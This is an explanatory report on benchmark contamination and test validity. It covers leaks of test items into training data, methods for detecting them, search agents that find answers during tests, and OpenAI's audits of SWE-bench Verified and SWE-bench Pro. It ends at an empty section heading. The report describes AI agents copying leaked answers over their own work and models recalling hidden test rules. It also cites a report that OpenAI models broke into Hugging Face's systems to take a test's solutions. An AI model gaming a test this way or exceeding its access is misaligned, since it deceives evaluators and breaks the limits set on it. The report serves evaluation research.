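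A model can reach a correct answer without doing the mathematics that the problem's author intended. When Tier 4 appeared, models had solved three of its problems, each time by relying on true assumptions that they had not properly justified. GPT-5.4 Pro solved another after apparently finding a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the intended work. Finding an obscure paper is a useful research skill, but it is different from proving the result. The last problem provides better evidence that a model did the intended mathematics. Its author, Jay Pantone of Marquette University, told Epoch AI that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, whereas Astra's solution was quite close to his own.

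Tests that require proofs avoid this difficulty. In October 2026, First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, gave five systems ten problems with known solutions of at most 12 pages. Thirty experts graded the anonymous answers and deducted points for wrong ones. Astra solved seven problems for $36, and ProofCouncil, an academic team's scaffold built on Astra, solved nine for $1,888. Each had solved two fewer in the previous round. Every problem was solved by at least one system. These results strongly support the view that the gains on FrontierMath were real, because the problems were new, experts read the arguments, and the same model did well. Seven of ten is lower than 97.6%, but with so few problems the difference could come from the choice of problems as much as from the demand for proofs. The reviewers also found that only four of Astra's ten solutions cited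 earlier work adequately, which someone grading only final answers would not see.

Models have also solved problems whose answers nobody knew, so they could not have used a leaked answer key. Astra helped to prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie at most 186 apart. The bound had stood at 246 for more than a decade until the mathematician Julia Stadlmann recently lowered it to 240. Astra also improved a bound on unusually large gaps between primes, where one term had not changed for more than 80 years.

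In October OpenAI released many more results from an internal model, which it announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 372 problems, of which 63% have full solutions and another 27% have solutions for special cases. Of the 372 problems, 42% have a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI withdrew three of the proofs and repaired 14. Aaronson (2026) writes in *The Mathocalypse* that he knows of no direct practical use for any of the results, but he has no doubt that mathematicians who understood the new ideas in them could do "all sorts of new things."

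These successes are good evidence that models can do research, but weaker evidence of how often they succeed. OpenAI tried about 4,000 problems to get these 372, a rate of roughly 9%, or about 6% counting only full solutions. In Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős*, Astra solved two of 68 open problems with a budget of $300 for each problem. An open problem may need an idea that nobody has had, or may have no accessible solution, whereas every Tier 4 question came from someone who had already worked out an answer. Astra's score of 97.6% shows that it can nearly always answer such questions, which is much more than the mathematicians of 2024 expected by now.

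## How test questions and answers reach the models

OpenAI had most of the answers to FrontierMath because it had paid for the benchmark. Most leaks, though, come through the web. Developers train models on text from the web, where the questions in a public benchmark appear along with copies, solutions and discussions of them. Models with search tools can also look up a question while answering it.

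There are four main routes, and people do not regard them all as cheating.

| Route | Example | Usual view |
|---|---|---|
| Exact test items in the training data | A training file contains a copy of the test and its answers | Cheating if deliberate, a serious error if not |
| Paraphrases and discussions of test items | A forum post solves a reworded test question | Usually accidental and hard to avoid |
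| Practice on similar tasks | A developer writes thousands of new problems in the benchmark's style | Disputed |
| Retrieval during the test | An agent finds a web page that lists the answers | Searching is often allowed, but copying the test's own answers defeats its purpose |

The dispute about practice is partly about what a score means. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), an audit of several recent models, uses the word "benchmaxxing" for efforts to raise a benchmark score without training on the test items. A developer might write similar examples, train the model on the answer format or guess what the grader rewards. Students prepare for exams in much the same way, but if practice helps a model only with that style of question, people who take the score as a sign of general ability will overestimate it.

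Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, consider the objection that this hardly matters because developers could try to train models on every common kind of task, which would make the models useful even if they did badly on unfamiliar ones. The researchers accept the point but want developers who do this to say so, since a test score normally implies success on problems unlike those in training.

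Outsiders also have difficulty telling a deliberate leak from an accident. Spiesberger and colleagues found at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a collection of logic puzzles, in the training data of the model Olmo 3. The Olmo team had filtered its data for test items and reported a ZebraLogic score. It has since fixed the error. Outsiders could find the error only because the team, unlike most leading developers, publishes its training data.

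### How much leaks raise a score

Researchers can measure the effect of leaks most clearly by adding test items to the training data themselves. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) describes three versions of a small Qwen model from Alibaba. The first, trained on 15,000 ordinary examples, averaged 42.5% on six benchmarks. The second, trained on 10,000 ordinary examples and three copies of all six benchmarks, averaged 53.3%, a gain of 10.8 points. The third, trained on 1.2 million ordinary examples and no leaked items, averaged 61.2%. The leaked answers raised the average with little training data, but left it far below a perfect score.

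The effect also depends on the size of the model and the timing of the leak. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) reports that scores on MATH rose with the number of copies of its test set in the training data, and that larger models scored higher. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) confirms that models can forget test questions they saw early in training. However, *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026) found that post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, can revive the effect of an earlier leak and raise scores by up to 4 points. With one common training method, the models improved on the leaked benchmarks, GSM8K and MBPP, but not on similar tests that had not leaked.

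Reworded questions can have a large effect too. Spiesberger and colleagues searched about 260 gigabytes of Olmo 3's training data for "semantic duplicates", items that are worded differently from a test question but teach a model how to solve it. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP and for 76% of the competitive programming problems in CodeForces. From the MBPP results, they estimated that about 4 in every 10,000 training examples duplicate any given test item.

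They then reproduced that rate with MuSR, a set of reasoning problems based on long stories. They trained three small models on 10,000 examples, 500 of which were reworded versions of half the MuSR problems. These models scored 13 to 17 points higher on that half than models trained only on clean examples, and 10 to 11 points higher on the other half.

Those gains are probably not typical. MBPP consists of simple programming exercises that many people have written about, while Olmo 3's data contained no natural duplicates of MuSR. Part of the gap for Olmo arose because the model with clean data got worse during training. The experiment is better evidence that rewordings can raise scores on a widely copied benchmark than that they have raised benchmark scores in general.

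### Searching the training data

To remove leaks, developers usually break each test item into short overlapping passages, search the training data for them and delete any document that matches. OpenAI looked for runs of 13 words when it trained GPT-3 and for runs of 50 characters with GPT-4.

*BAITBENCH* (2026), a study of shortcuts that AI agents take, points out that a paraphrase easily gets past this kind of filter. Spiesberger and colleagues tried several developers' filters on the duplicates they had found. The best filter removed 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates. All the filters together removed 10.9% of the CodeForces duplicates and only 0.6% of the MBPP duplicates.

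A more thorough search compares meaning. The developer converts each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar content have similar lists, and a language model then checks whether the closest pairs are duplicates. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) combines exact matching, a search for near-duplicates and a comparison of meaning to check 1,535 training tasks against 3,251 test items, a manageable total of about 5 million possible pairs. Checking all the text used to train a large model is much harder, and Spiesberger and colleagues could search only 1% of Olmo 3's pretraining data. Their language model also missed some duplicates, including 30% of the CodeForces pairs in which the test problem was a special case of the training problem.

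Benchmark makers can put a unique marker, called a canary string, in their test files so that developers can delete every document containing it from their training data. This fails if someone removes the marker from a copy. Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, found copies of HLE and GPQA without their markers on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and data. A forum post that discusses a question is also unlikely to include the marker.

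### Asking a model to recite the test

Outsiders who cannot see the training data can look for traces of test questions in the model's output. One older method is to give a model the first half of a question and check whether it can complete the rest. But the first half may contain enough clues for the model to guess the rest well.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* uses a stricter test on base models, which have not yet had the training that turns them into assistants:

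1. Give the model a few solved examples from a benchmark and one test question.
2. Let it continue writing after it has answered.
3. Compare the extra text with the other questions in the test set.
4. Count a question as leaked only if the model writes out the whole question, any options and the reference answer, with no differences except in capitals and spacing.

Some models wrote out long stretches of the test. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval, including a misspelling of "example" in one of the problems. A model is very unlikely to produce such text without having seen it. The table shows the results for four base models. The last column gives each model's average after the researchers marked every recited question wrong.

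| Base model | HumanEval recited | GSM8K recited | Average on 20 benchmarks | Adjusted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 0.8% | 77.95 | 76.48 |
| Hy3-preview (Tencent) | 6.7% | 5.1% | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5 (Xiaomi) | 73.8% | 4.4% | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 80.1% | 85.17 | 68.55 |

The adjustment moves ERNIE from first place to last and lowers its HumanEval score from 100% to 3.7%, although ERNIE could probably have solved many of these short programming problems without having seen them before. The adjusted average is therefore a poor estimate of ability, though the recitation is strong evidence of a leak.

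The method also misses leaks. ERNIE recited only 6% of HumanEval+, which has the same problems as HumanEval but more tests and revised reference solutions. The strict matching rule treats most of these problems as new to ERNIE, although it had plainly seen them. The method can also produce false alarms. All four models appeared to recite 13% to 14% of WinoGrande, but its questions come in nearly identical pairs, so a model can write one by slightly changing the other.

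Researchers check assistants for knowledge of hidden test rules and have run similar memory probes on SWE-bench Verified. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* tested two models from Moonshot AI on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. Rules from the hidden tests appeared in Kimi K3.1 Pro's output on nine of 63 tasks and in the output of its predecessor, Kimi K3, on one. In a music task, K3.1 Pro's output listed the exact vocal ranges that the tests checked, although these were not in the instructions.

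A capable model could guess some of these rules, and vocal ranges are standard material in harmony textbooks. But when Schaeffer and Räuker edited a task so that its instructions contradicted a hidden rule, K3.1 still followed the hidden rule, which is harder to explain by guessing or textbook knowledge.

### Writing a twin test

Another approach is to write new questions that closely match the old ones and compare the scores. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) did this for GSM8K with GSM1k, a set of 1,205 problems written by people without help from language models.

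The writers looked at examples from GSM8K and wrote new problems with the same number of steps. Other people then solved the problems without seeing the answers, and the researchers discarded any problem if the two answers differed. Of the 2,108 original problems, 1,375 passed all the reviews. The researchers then removed 170 more so that the sizes of the answers matched those in GSM8K.

They also checked that the two tests were equally hard. People who saw four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 22% of the time, close to the 20% expected by chance. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems or 4.1 old ones. Two language models whose training data predated GSM8K also scored about the same on both tests.

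Some models scored as much as about 8 points lower on GSM1k, a set of new problems written to resemble those in GSM8k, than on GSM8k itself. Most models in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems. For a model that scores around 80%, the standard error of the gap is about 1.6 points, so an 8-point drop is very unlikely to be chance, but a drop of 2 or 3 points could be. The leading models of 2024 showed little or no drop. Even Phi-2, which lost 6 points, solved more than half the new problems, so it had not simply memorized answers.

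A drop shows that a model does better on the old questions, but not why. To look for memorization, Zhang and colleagues calculated how probable each model found the text of GSM8K:

(1/c) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here c is the number of characters, and p is the probability that the model gives to each piece of text, given the text before it. A higher result means the text is more familiar or more predictable to the model. Models with higher results tended to have larger drops, but there were clear exceptions. One of the models with the largest drops gave the test text a fairly low probability. The Llemma models were trained on data that included a few GSM8K questions, but they showed almost no drop. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some developers may have trained on similar problems or used GSM8K scores to choose which version of a model to keep.

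A twin test can also miss a large gain, because it detects memorized answers better than improvement from practice. When Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on exact copies of half the MuSR problems, its accuracy rose from 66% to 88% on that half and 87% on the other, so comparing the two halves would have revealed almost nothing. With MBPP, the same experiment added 17 points on the copied half and only 2 on the other, so a twin test would have worked well.

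Changing old tasks is quicker than writing new ones. MaxxBench makes small changes to 89 tasks from the software benchmark DeepSWE. When *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated the comparison, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's score fell from 75.8% to 62.5% and Kimi K3.1 Pro's from 83.8% to 68.0%. But the changes may have made the tasks harder. Testing a model that wasn't trained on DeepSWE would help to settle this, as testing the two older models did for GSM1k.

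### Comparing tasks by date

If a benchmark includes tasks from many dates, evaluators can compare a model's scores on tasks from before and after its training cutoff, the date when its training data ends. A sudden drop in scores at the cutoff suggests that the model had seen some of the older tasks. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) describes a related check for whether scores on one benchmark become unusually high, compared with scores on others, after that benchmark's release.

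Comparing a model's scores on older and newer tasks takes little effort, but the newer tasks may be harder, and there are often few of them. If a model solves 60% of 200 older tasks and 45% of 50 newer ones, the 15-point gap is only 1.9 standard errors, so it could be due to chance.

The cutoff may also be unclear. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 gives May 2025 as the cutoff for public web data. The company also trained the model on data from contractors, other companies and users who had agreed to share it, but the card gives no date for that data. The method cannot work for this model on HLE anyway, because the makers finalized the exam in April 2025, before the cutoff.

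### Finding answers during the test

Han and colleagues at Scale AI measured search-time contamination by testing three search agents from Perplexity in May and June 2025. They counted a question as contaminated if the agent retrieved a Hugging Face page with the benchmark's name in its address. This happened for about 3.4% of the questions in HLE, 1% in SimpleQA (a test of short factual questions) and 2% to 4% in GPQA. In one case, an agent worked out its own answer, found a different one in a copy of HLE and submitted that instead.

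When the researchers then blocked Hugging Face and repeated the contaminated questions, accuracy on them fell by about 15%. If this means 15 percentage points, an agent with 84 contaminated HLE questions would lose about 13 correct answers, or half a percentage point of its total score. If it means 15% of the earlier accuracy, the effect would be smaller.

In the same study, one agent's accuracy on HLE was more than 20 points higher on the contaminated questions than on the rest, and another's was more than 10 points higher. But the contaminated questions may have been easier. Even if leaked answers caused a 20-point gap, they would raise the overall score by only about 0.7 points.

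The total effect of leaked answers may be larger because other sites also host them. Scores fell when Han and colleagues limited searches to pages from before HLE's release, but the date filter was imperfect and may also have excluded legitimately useful pages. The problem also varies by agent, and those from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page.

#### Three grades of leakage

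An agent can find a page about a benchmark without finding any answers. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, therefore distinguish three grades of leakage:

- **Benchmark metadata leakage:** the search results include links that name the benchmark or lead to sites that often host test questions.
- **Question-context leakage:** the agent opens a page with the wording of the question or the passage it came from, but not the answer.
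- **Explicit answer leakage:** the page contains both the question and its answer.

They ran Alibaba's Tongyi Deep Research on six sets of medical and biological questions. The table shows how often it found explicit answers.

| Benchmark | Questions | Answer found | Accuracy when found | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 24.3% | 95% | 87.3% |
| MMLU (medical) | 544 | 7.7% | 98% | 94.9% |
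| Medbullets | 298 | 3.0% | 89% | 76.2% |
| MedQA | 1,273 | 2.7% | 97% | 91.3% |
| HLE (biology and chemistry) | 149 | 2.0% | 100% | 24.8% |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 0.9% | 74% | 40.6% |

The two milder grades of leakage did not reliably raise accuracy. Models were more accurate on questions with metadata leakage in four of the benchmarks and less accurate in the other two.

Wang and colleagues report that leakage inflated scores by up to 4% on HLE. This appears to be the difference between 24.8% on all 149 questions and 20.8% on the 77 with no sign of leakage. The standard error on 77 questions is about 4.6 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The agent found the answers to three HLE questions, which could have added at most 2 points to its score.

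The effect was probably larger on MedMCQA, where the agent found 507 answers. These answers added about 2.5 points to its score if it would otherwise have done as well on those questions as on the ones with only metadata leakage, and about 5.5 points if it would have done only as well as it did across the benchmark without web search.

Frequent leakage does not always inflate scores much. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions. It scored 99% with search, but it also scored 97% without it.

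#### What developers do about it

Developers can block certain sites and search an agent's records for copied answers. Anthropic's system card lists the sites it blocked for HLE. In February 2026, an improved check found three more cases of cheating on HLE, and the company lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score from 53.1% to 53.0%. On BrowseComp, a test of web research, Anthropic removed the leaks behind 11 suspect answers and reran those questions, and the model still got eight right. Marking every leaked question wrong can therefore underestimate a model's ability.

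On its leaderboard, Zoom marks HLE scores whose developers mention filtering, and warns that blocking Hugging Face alone is not enough. Grok 4 Heavy's announced score of 44.4% has no such mark, though its developer may have used a filter without saying so. Blocking a site may also fail against agents that can hack. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 and took the solutions to a test.

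### Why private tests also leak

Keeping a benchmark private slows leaks but does not prevent them. Most leading models run only on their developers' servers, so evaluators have to send the questions there. Zhang and colleagues did this with GSM1k. They thought developers were unlikely to train on these questions, but held a few others back as a precaution. Agents that search the web may also pass parts of a question to search engines and other sites. Han and colleagues warn that publishing an agent's search records can expose the questions again.

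Question writers and reviewers can also leak a problem by talking about it, using it in teaching or including the same idea in a paper. Confidentiality agreements like those for FrontierMath reduce this risk, but evaluators cannot easily check whether everyone has kept to them. Some questions come from material that was already online.

Developers can learn a test's style from sample questions and published descriptions, even if every private question stays secret. In the MuSR experiment, practice on half the problems also raised scores on the other half. HLE's public questions could similarly serve as practice for its private set.

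*BAITBENCH* notes that repeated testing on the same private set also reveals information about it. Critics of OpenAI's access to FrontierMath had a similar worry, but repeated testing can reveal information even if nobody at the company has read the questions.

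## Why OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro

The tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from public software projects, so the fixes were online before the benchmark existed. In February 2026 OpenAI, which had published the benchmark 18 months earlier, stopped reporting scores on it. The company's reasons were that models had seen some of the answers and that many tests rejected correct work. It recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but withdrew that advice in July after finding faults in about 30% of its tasks.

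### One task from start to finish

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example of a good task from SymPy, a Python library for algebra. A user reported on GitHub that kernS, a function that converts text into a mathematical expression, crashed on the text "(2*x)/(x-1)". The report included the lines that caused the crash and the error message, which showed that the function used a variable called kern before giving it a value.

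A model taking the test can search the unrepaired code for kernS, run the example to reproduce the crash and edit the function, for example so that the faulty line runs only when kern has a value. It then submits its edits as a patch. One of the hidden tests gives kernS the same text and checks that the result equals 2x/(x − 1). The report describes everything this test checks, so any patch that fixes the bug should pass it.

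A task from scikit-learn, a machine learning library, was much less fair. A user had reported that one function ignored a setting called copy. The hidden test required the function to show a warning that the setting was out of date, in the exact words the project's developers had agreed on in a later discussion. The model could not see that discussion, and it failed if it made the setting work, which was a reasonable response to the report.

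### How 1,699 problems became 500

The scikit-learn task was in the original SWE-bench. To remove tasks like it, OpenAI and the SWE-bench team had 93 Python developers review 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. Three developers rated each task from 0 to 3 for how unclear its description was and how likely its tests were to reject valid solutions. A single rating of 2 or 3 was enough to remove a task.

The reviewers flagged 38.3% of the problems for unclear descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests. Many had both faults. About 540 problems passed the filter. From these, OpenAI kept as many as possible that would take a developer more than an hour, then chose others at random to reach 500. Even so, 196 of the 500 would take less than 15 minutes.

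GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new one. Part of the rise came from the new benchmark's larger share of easy tasks. But scores also rose among tasks of similar estimated difficulty, as would be expected if the filter had removed impossible tasks and not just hard ones.

The reviewers had time to study each project but were not necessarily experts in it. Unfair tests were also hard to spot, because reviewers had to think of correct solutions that differed from the gold patch. In 2025, Brand and Denain looked for faults that the reviewers had missed. They found 85 tasks that none of five leading systems could solve, examined 40 of them and judged 14 invalid. From this they estimated that 5% to 10% of the whole benchmark was faulty.

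### The audit of February 2026

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. The company wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were limiting progress, so it selected 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs of the benchmark. At least six experienced engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they reported.

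The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. The table converts OpenAI's percentages into numbers of tasks.

| Finding | Share of the 138 | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tests too narrow: they require details of one particular solution | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests too wide: they check for things the description leaves out | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other faults | 5.1% | 7 |
| No serious fault found | 40.6% | 56 |

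A task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code for mistakes, had tests that were too narrow. A user wanted diagrams of a program to show the type of each value, such as text or a number, when the code stated it. The developer who made the change happened to put part of it in a new function called get_annotation. The hidden tests import that function by name and crash if it doesn't exist, so a model could produce correct diagrams and still fail because it had given its function a different name.

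The example of a test that was too wide comes from SymPy. The function nthroot_mod solves equations in modular arithmetic, where only the remainder after division matters. SymPy's developers fixed three problems with it in one change. The benchmark's description mentions only one of them, that the function sometimes missed zero as a solution, but the tests cover all three. OpenAI's models often fixed that problem and then failed the tests for the other two.

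The audit covered 138 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and found 82 flawed, which is 59.4% of the audited tasks and 16.4% of the full benchmark. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* mistakenly reports that at least 59.4% of all the benchmark's tasks are flawed. A model that failed those 82 tasks and solved the rest would score 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. The best score at the time, 80.9%, was only about 13 tasks below that.

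The audit could have missed faults in the other 362 tasks, which o3 solved reliably. Some of their tests may be too narrow but happen to accept the solution that most models write. Others may be too lenient. Auditing the tasks that a model fails will find tests that are too strict, but is unlikely to find lenient ones.

### What the models remembered

OpenAI first suspected a leak when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. One came from Django, a framework for building websites. Its hidden tests required a setting called edit_only, which the task description did not explicitly ask for. The setting appeared in GPT-5.2's written reasoning, along with a guess that Django had added it in version 4.1 or 4.2 (it was 4.1). The model may have learned this from Django's release notes rather than from the benchmark, but the knowledge gave it an advantage either way.

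To look for leaks in other models, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the task's identifier, description, gold patch and tests. GPT-5 had 15 turns to draw out details and could change its approach after each reply. A second model rated how much new information about the task each reply contained. In the strongest cases, another model checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much, and OpenAI's staff reviewed the published examples.

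All three models recalled details of some tasks. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of a Django bug report and the exact code change, including the line numbers. After GPT-5 mentioned missing usernames, GPT-5.2 recalled a new condition in Django's login code that covered missing passwords as well. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the astronomy library Astropy word for word, along with the code beneath it.

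This is good evidence that the models had seen the projects' code and at least some of the fixes, but much weaker evidence that their scores were inflated. The Astropy fix only deleted lines, and Opus 4.5 quoted those lines, which any model taking the test would see in the code it receives. Gemini's version of the bug report already contains the corrected code, so remembering the fix would have added little.

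OpenAI also does not say how many tasks each model recalled. GPT-5 had the answers and could have given the models hints that the checks missed. But OpenAI ran the same probe on SWE-bench Pro and found fewer and milder cases, with no model reproducing a complete gold patch. If GPT-5's hints had caused most of the results, the results on the two benchmarks should have been more similar.

### How a model could score 93.9%

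In April 2026, two months after the audit, Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview that the model averaged 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified over five runs, or about 469 tasks per run. Even if the model solved all 418 tasks that OpenAI had not found to be flawed, it must also have passed about 51 of the 82 flawed ones. By the same calculation, Claude Mythos 5, which scored 95.5% in June, must have passed at least 59 of the flawed tasks.

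Commenters in a Hacker News discussion of OpenAI's audit, *SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, asked how models were solving impossible tasks. The models may have memorized the solutions, but OpenAI had described the flawed tasks as "extremely difficult or impossible", and many were probably not impossible. Its engineers looked for tests that could reject a correct solution, and such a test may still accept many others.

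If q is the share of the flawed tasks that an honest solver passes, the highest score it can reach is:

83.6% + 16.4% × q

A solver that passed half of them could score 91.8%. To reach 93.9%, it would have to pass about 63%.

Models could guess some of the hidden requirements. The name get_annotation follows the pattern of get_visibility, which pylint's tests import from the same file, and OpenAI accepts that some models might choose it. In the SymPy task, a careful engineer repairing nthroot_mod might notice and fix its other two problems. Stronger models should be better at guessing names and noticing related problems, so part of the rise above 83.6% could come from real skill. But guessing a function's name is a small part of that skill, and a user who never asked for a particular name would not care whether the model guessed it.

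#### Anthropic's check for memorization

Anthropic looked for signs of memorization by having a Claude model compare each patch with the gold patch and estimate the probability that the tested model had copied it from memory. Signs included identical code where other solutions were possible and comments with the same distinctive wording. Anthropic told the checking model to ignore similarities that any competent programmer would produce. A simpler program also searched for long matching comments. If either check flagged even one attempt by any tested model, Anthropic treated the problem as potentially memorized.

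The checks did find signs of memorization. In one case, Mythos Preview worked out and tested its own solution, then submitted a patch with exactly the same helper functions as the gold patch. At Anthropic's main setting, the checks flagged 8% to 15% of the problems in each SWE-bench variant. But removing those problems reduced Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 by at most 3.5 points. On SWE-bench Verified the lead had been 13.1 points, so at least 9.6 points remained.

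Anthropic concludes that memorization does not explain the improvement. This is reasonable for the lead over Opus 4.6, especially as Mythos Preview also did better on the company's private coding tests, but it doesn't settle how the model passed 51 flawed tasks. A model that has memorized only the name of a required setting, as GPT-5.2 had with edit_only, could write the rest of the patch without copying, which would leave little for the checks to detect. Anthropic also acknowledges that its results are consistent with Mythos Preview having memorized some of the harder flagged problems. Reading the model's patches and reasoning for the 82 flawed tasks would provide the most direct evidence.

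The blog post *Incomparable SWE-bench Pro Scores* criticizes Anthropic for publishing a SWE-bench Pro score for a later model, Claude Opus 4.7, without saying which problems the company's checks had flagged. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) proposes that every leaderboard publish its audits and leakage checks, along with a second score on any cleaner subset of the tasks. The second score would show readers how much of a result depends on doubtful tasks.

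Uncertainty about the benchmark's ceiling also affects forecasts. A commenter on *Claude Mythos System Card Preview*, a LessWrong discussion, used a method to convert SWE-bench Verified scores into the length of task that a model can complete half the time. Opus 4.6's score of 80.8% gave an estimate of 6 hours, and Mythos Preview's 93.9% gave 34 hours. The commenter had never published the method because they didn't know where the benchmark levels off, so the results "could really be anything."

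#### The reply from SWE-bench's makers

Ofir Press, one of SWE-bench's creators, agreed with OpenAI in the Hacker News discussion that SWE-bench Verified was saturated, but put the saturation point at 93.9% and argued that any developer below that score still had room to improve. Press added that all benchmarks eventually become saturated, and that versions with other programming languages and with images were not yet saturated.

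Press did not dispute the faults in the tests, but disagreed with OpenAI about what a score between 80% and 94% means. OpenAI said improvements on the benchmark no longer reflected real progress in software development. That goes too far, since Mythos Preview also beat Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Pro, by 24 points. But a gain of two or three points in this range could easily come from remembered details or lucky guesses, so the room for improvement that Press sees is of limited use to a developer who wants to know whether a model has become better at programming.

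### SWE-bench Pro

Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) designed *SWE-Bench Pro* to avoid both problems that OpenAI later found in SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark, from Scale AI, has 1,865 tasks from 41 projects. Of these tasks, 731 are public, 858 are held out, and 276 come from start-ups' private code. The public code has licenses that require anyone who distributes a modified version to share it on the same terms. Deng and colleagues hoped this would discourage AI companies from training on the code, although it is still online.

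The tasks in SWE-bench Pro are also larger. Its average gold patch has 107 lines across four files, while 161 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified need a change of only one or two lines. To make the tests fairer, people added a list of requirements to each task and, where necessary, the names of the functions the tests call. Such a note would have solved the pylint problem.

GPT-5 solved 25.9% of the public tasks with this information and 8.4% without it. The extra detail probably also helped the model understand what to do, so the gap does not directly measure how many correct patches the tests would otherwise have rejected.

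According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the best score on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The starting figure makes the rise look steeper than it was. The 23.3% matches a result for GPT-5 at medium effort, limited to 50 steps and $2 per task. In their main results, Deng and colleagues report 41.8% for GPT-5 at high effort and 43.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the same tasks. From 43.6%, the best score roughly doubled, which is still fast for a benchmark meant to be difficult.

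#### The second audit

OpenAI audited SWE-bench Pro in much the same way as SWE-bench Verified, but with more help from AI. An automated filter examined the instructions, tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then investigated each of these by reading the project's code and running its tests. A researcher made the final decision on each task and judged 200 of them broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and identified 249 broken ones, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken.

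Some tests were too strict, and some descriptions left out things that the tests required. These are the first audit's narrow and wide tests, renamed. Other descriptions misled models. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task from Open Library, an online book catalog, whose instructions asked for one space where the hidden test expected two, so a model that followed the instructions failed. In the last group, tests checked too little of the requested work.

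OpenAI traces most of these faults to the source of the tasks. Developers on a shared project can ask each other what a request means, and they write tests to check one particular change, not every possible solution. Adding requirements to SWE-bench Pro removed some of the resulting problems but not all of them. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro and did not name a replacement.

#### Scores above the share of sound tasks

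A model can score 80.3% even if about 30% of the tasks are broken, because a broken task can raise a score as well as lower it. For example, a task might require a function that can read both old and new versions of a file, while its tests cover only the new version. An incomplete patch that handles only new files would then pass.

OpenAI's agents put 4.1% of the benchmark, or about 30 tasks, in this lenient group, while the engineers put 9.4% there, or about 69. A model that passed only these and every sound task would score about 77% by the agents' count and 75% by the engineers'. The top score was higher than either, so the model that earned it must also have passed between 26 and 36 tasks with other faults. Good guesses and memorization could explain these passes, as they could on SWE-bench Verified. Some models had also copied the solution from the record of later changes to a project,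 so Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro from its coding index in June 2026.

### Suspicions about OpenAI's motives

After the first audit, The Decoder suggested that OpenAI might have a strategic reason to retire SWE-bench Verified, because a leaked benchmark can make rivals look better, especially those with open models. OpenAI had already published the audit in February when a Hacker News commenter wondered in April whether the decision was a response to DeepSeek V4, a Chinese model that had come close to the leading models.

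The second audit attracted a similar accusation. The headline of Sina's *双标?! 刚被 Grok4.5 反超，OpenAI 立刻推翻自己曾经主推的 AI 编码基准* (2026) accuses OpenAI of double standards for rejecting SWE-bench Pro just after xAI's Grok 4.5 had overtaken it. OpenAI did have something to gain, because its agent Codex with GPT-5.5 had scored only 31 on SWE-bench Pro in Artificial Analysis' coding index, compared with 64 to 84 on the other tests. When Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-bench Pro with DeepSWE, the agent's index score rose from 65 to 76, which put it ahead of Anthropic's agent with Opus 4.8.

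However, Artificial Analysis made that change about three weeks before OpenAI published its audit, and for a different reason. The faults are also real whatever OpenAI's motives were, since anyone can read the pylint test and see that it requires a name that isn't in the description. The suspicion is more relevant to the timing, because a company with a commercial interest in the results may look harder for faults when its models are behind. It would be better if someone without that interest ran such audits regularly.

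### Whether maintainers would accept the patches

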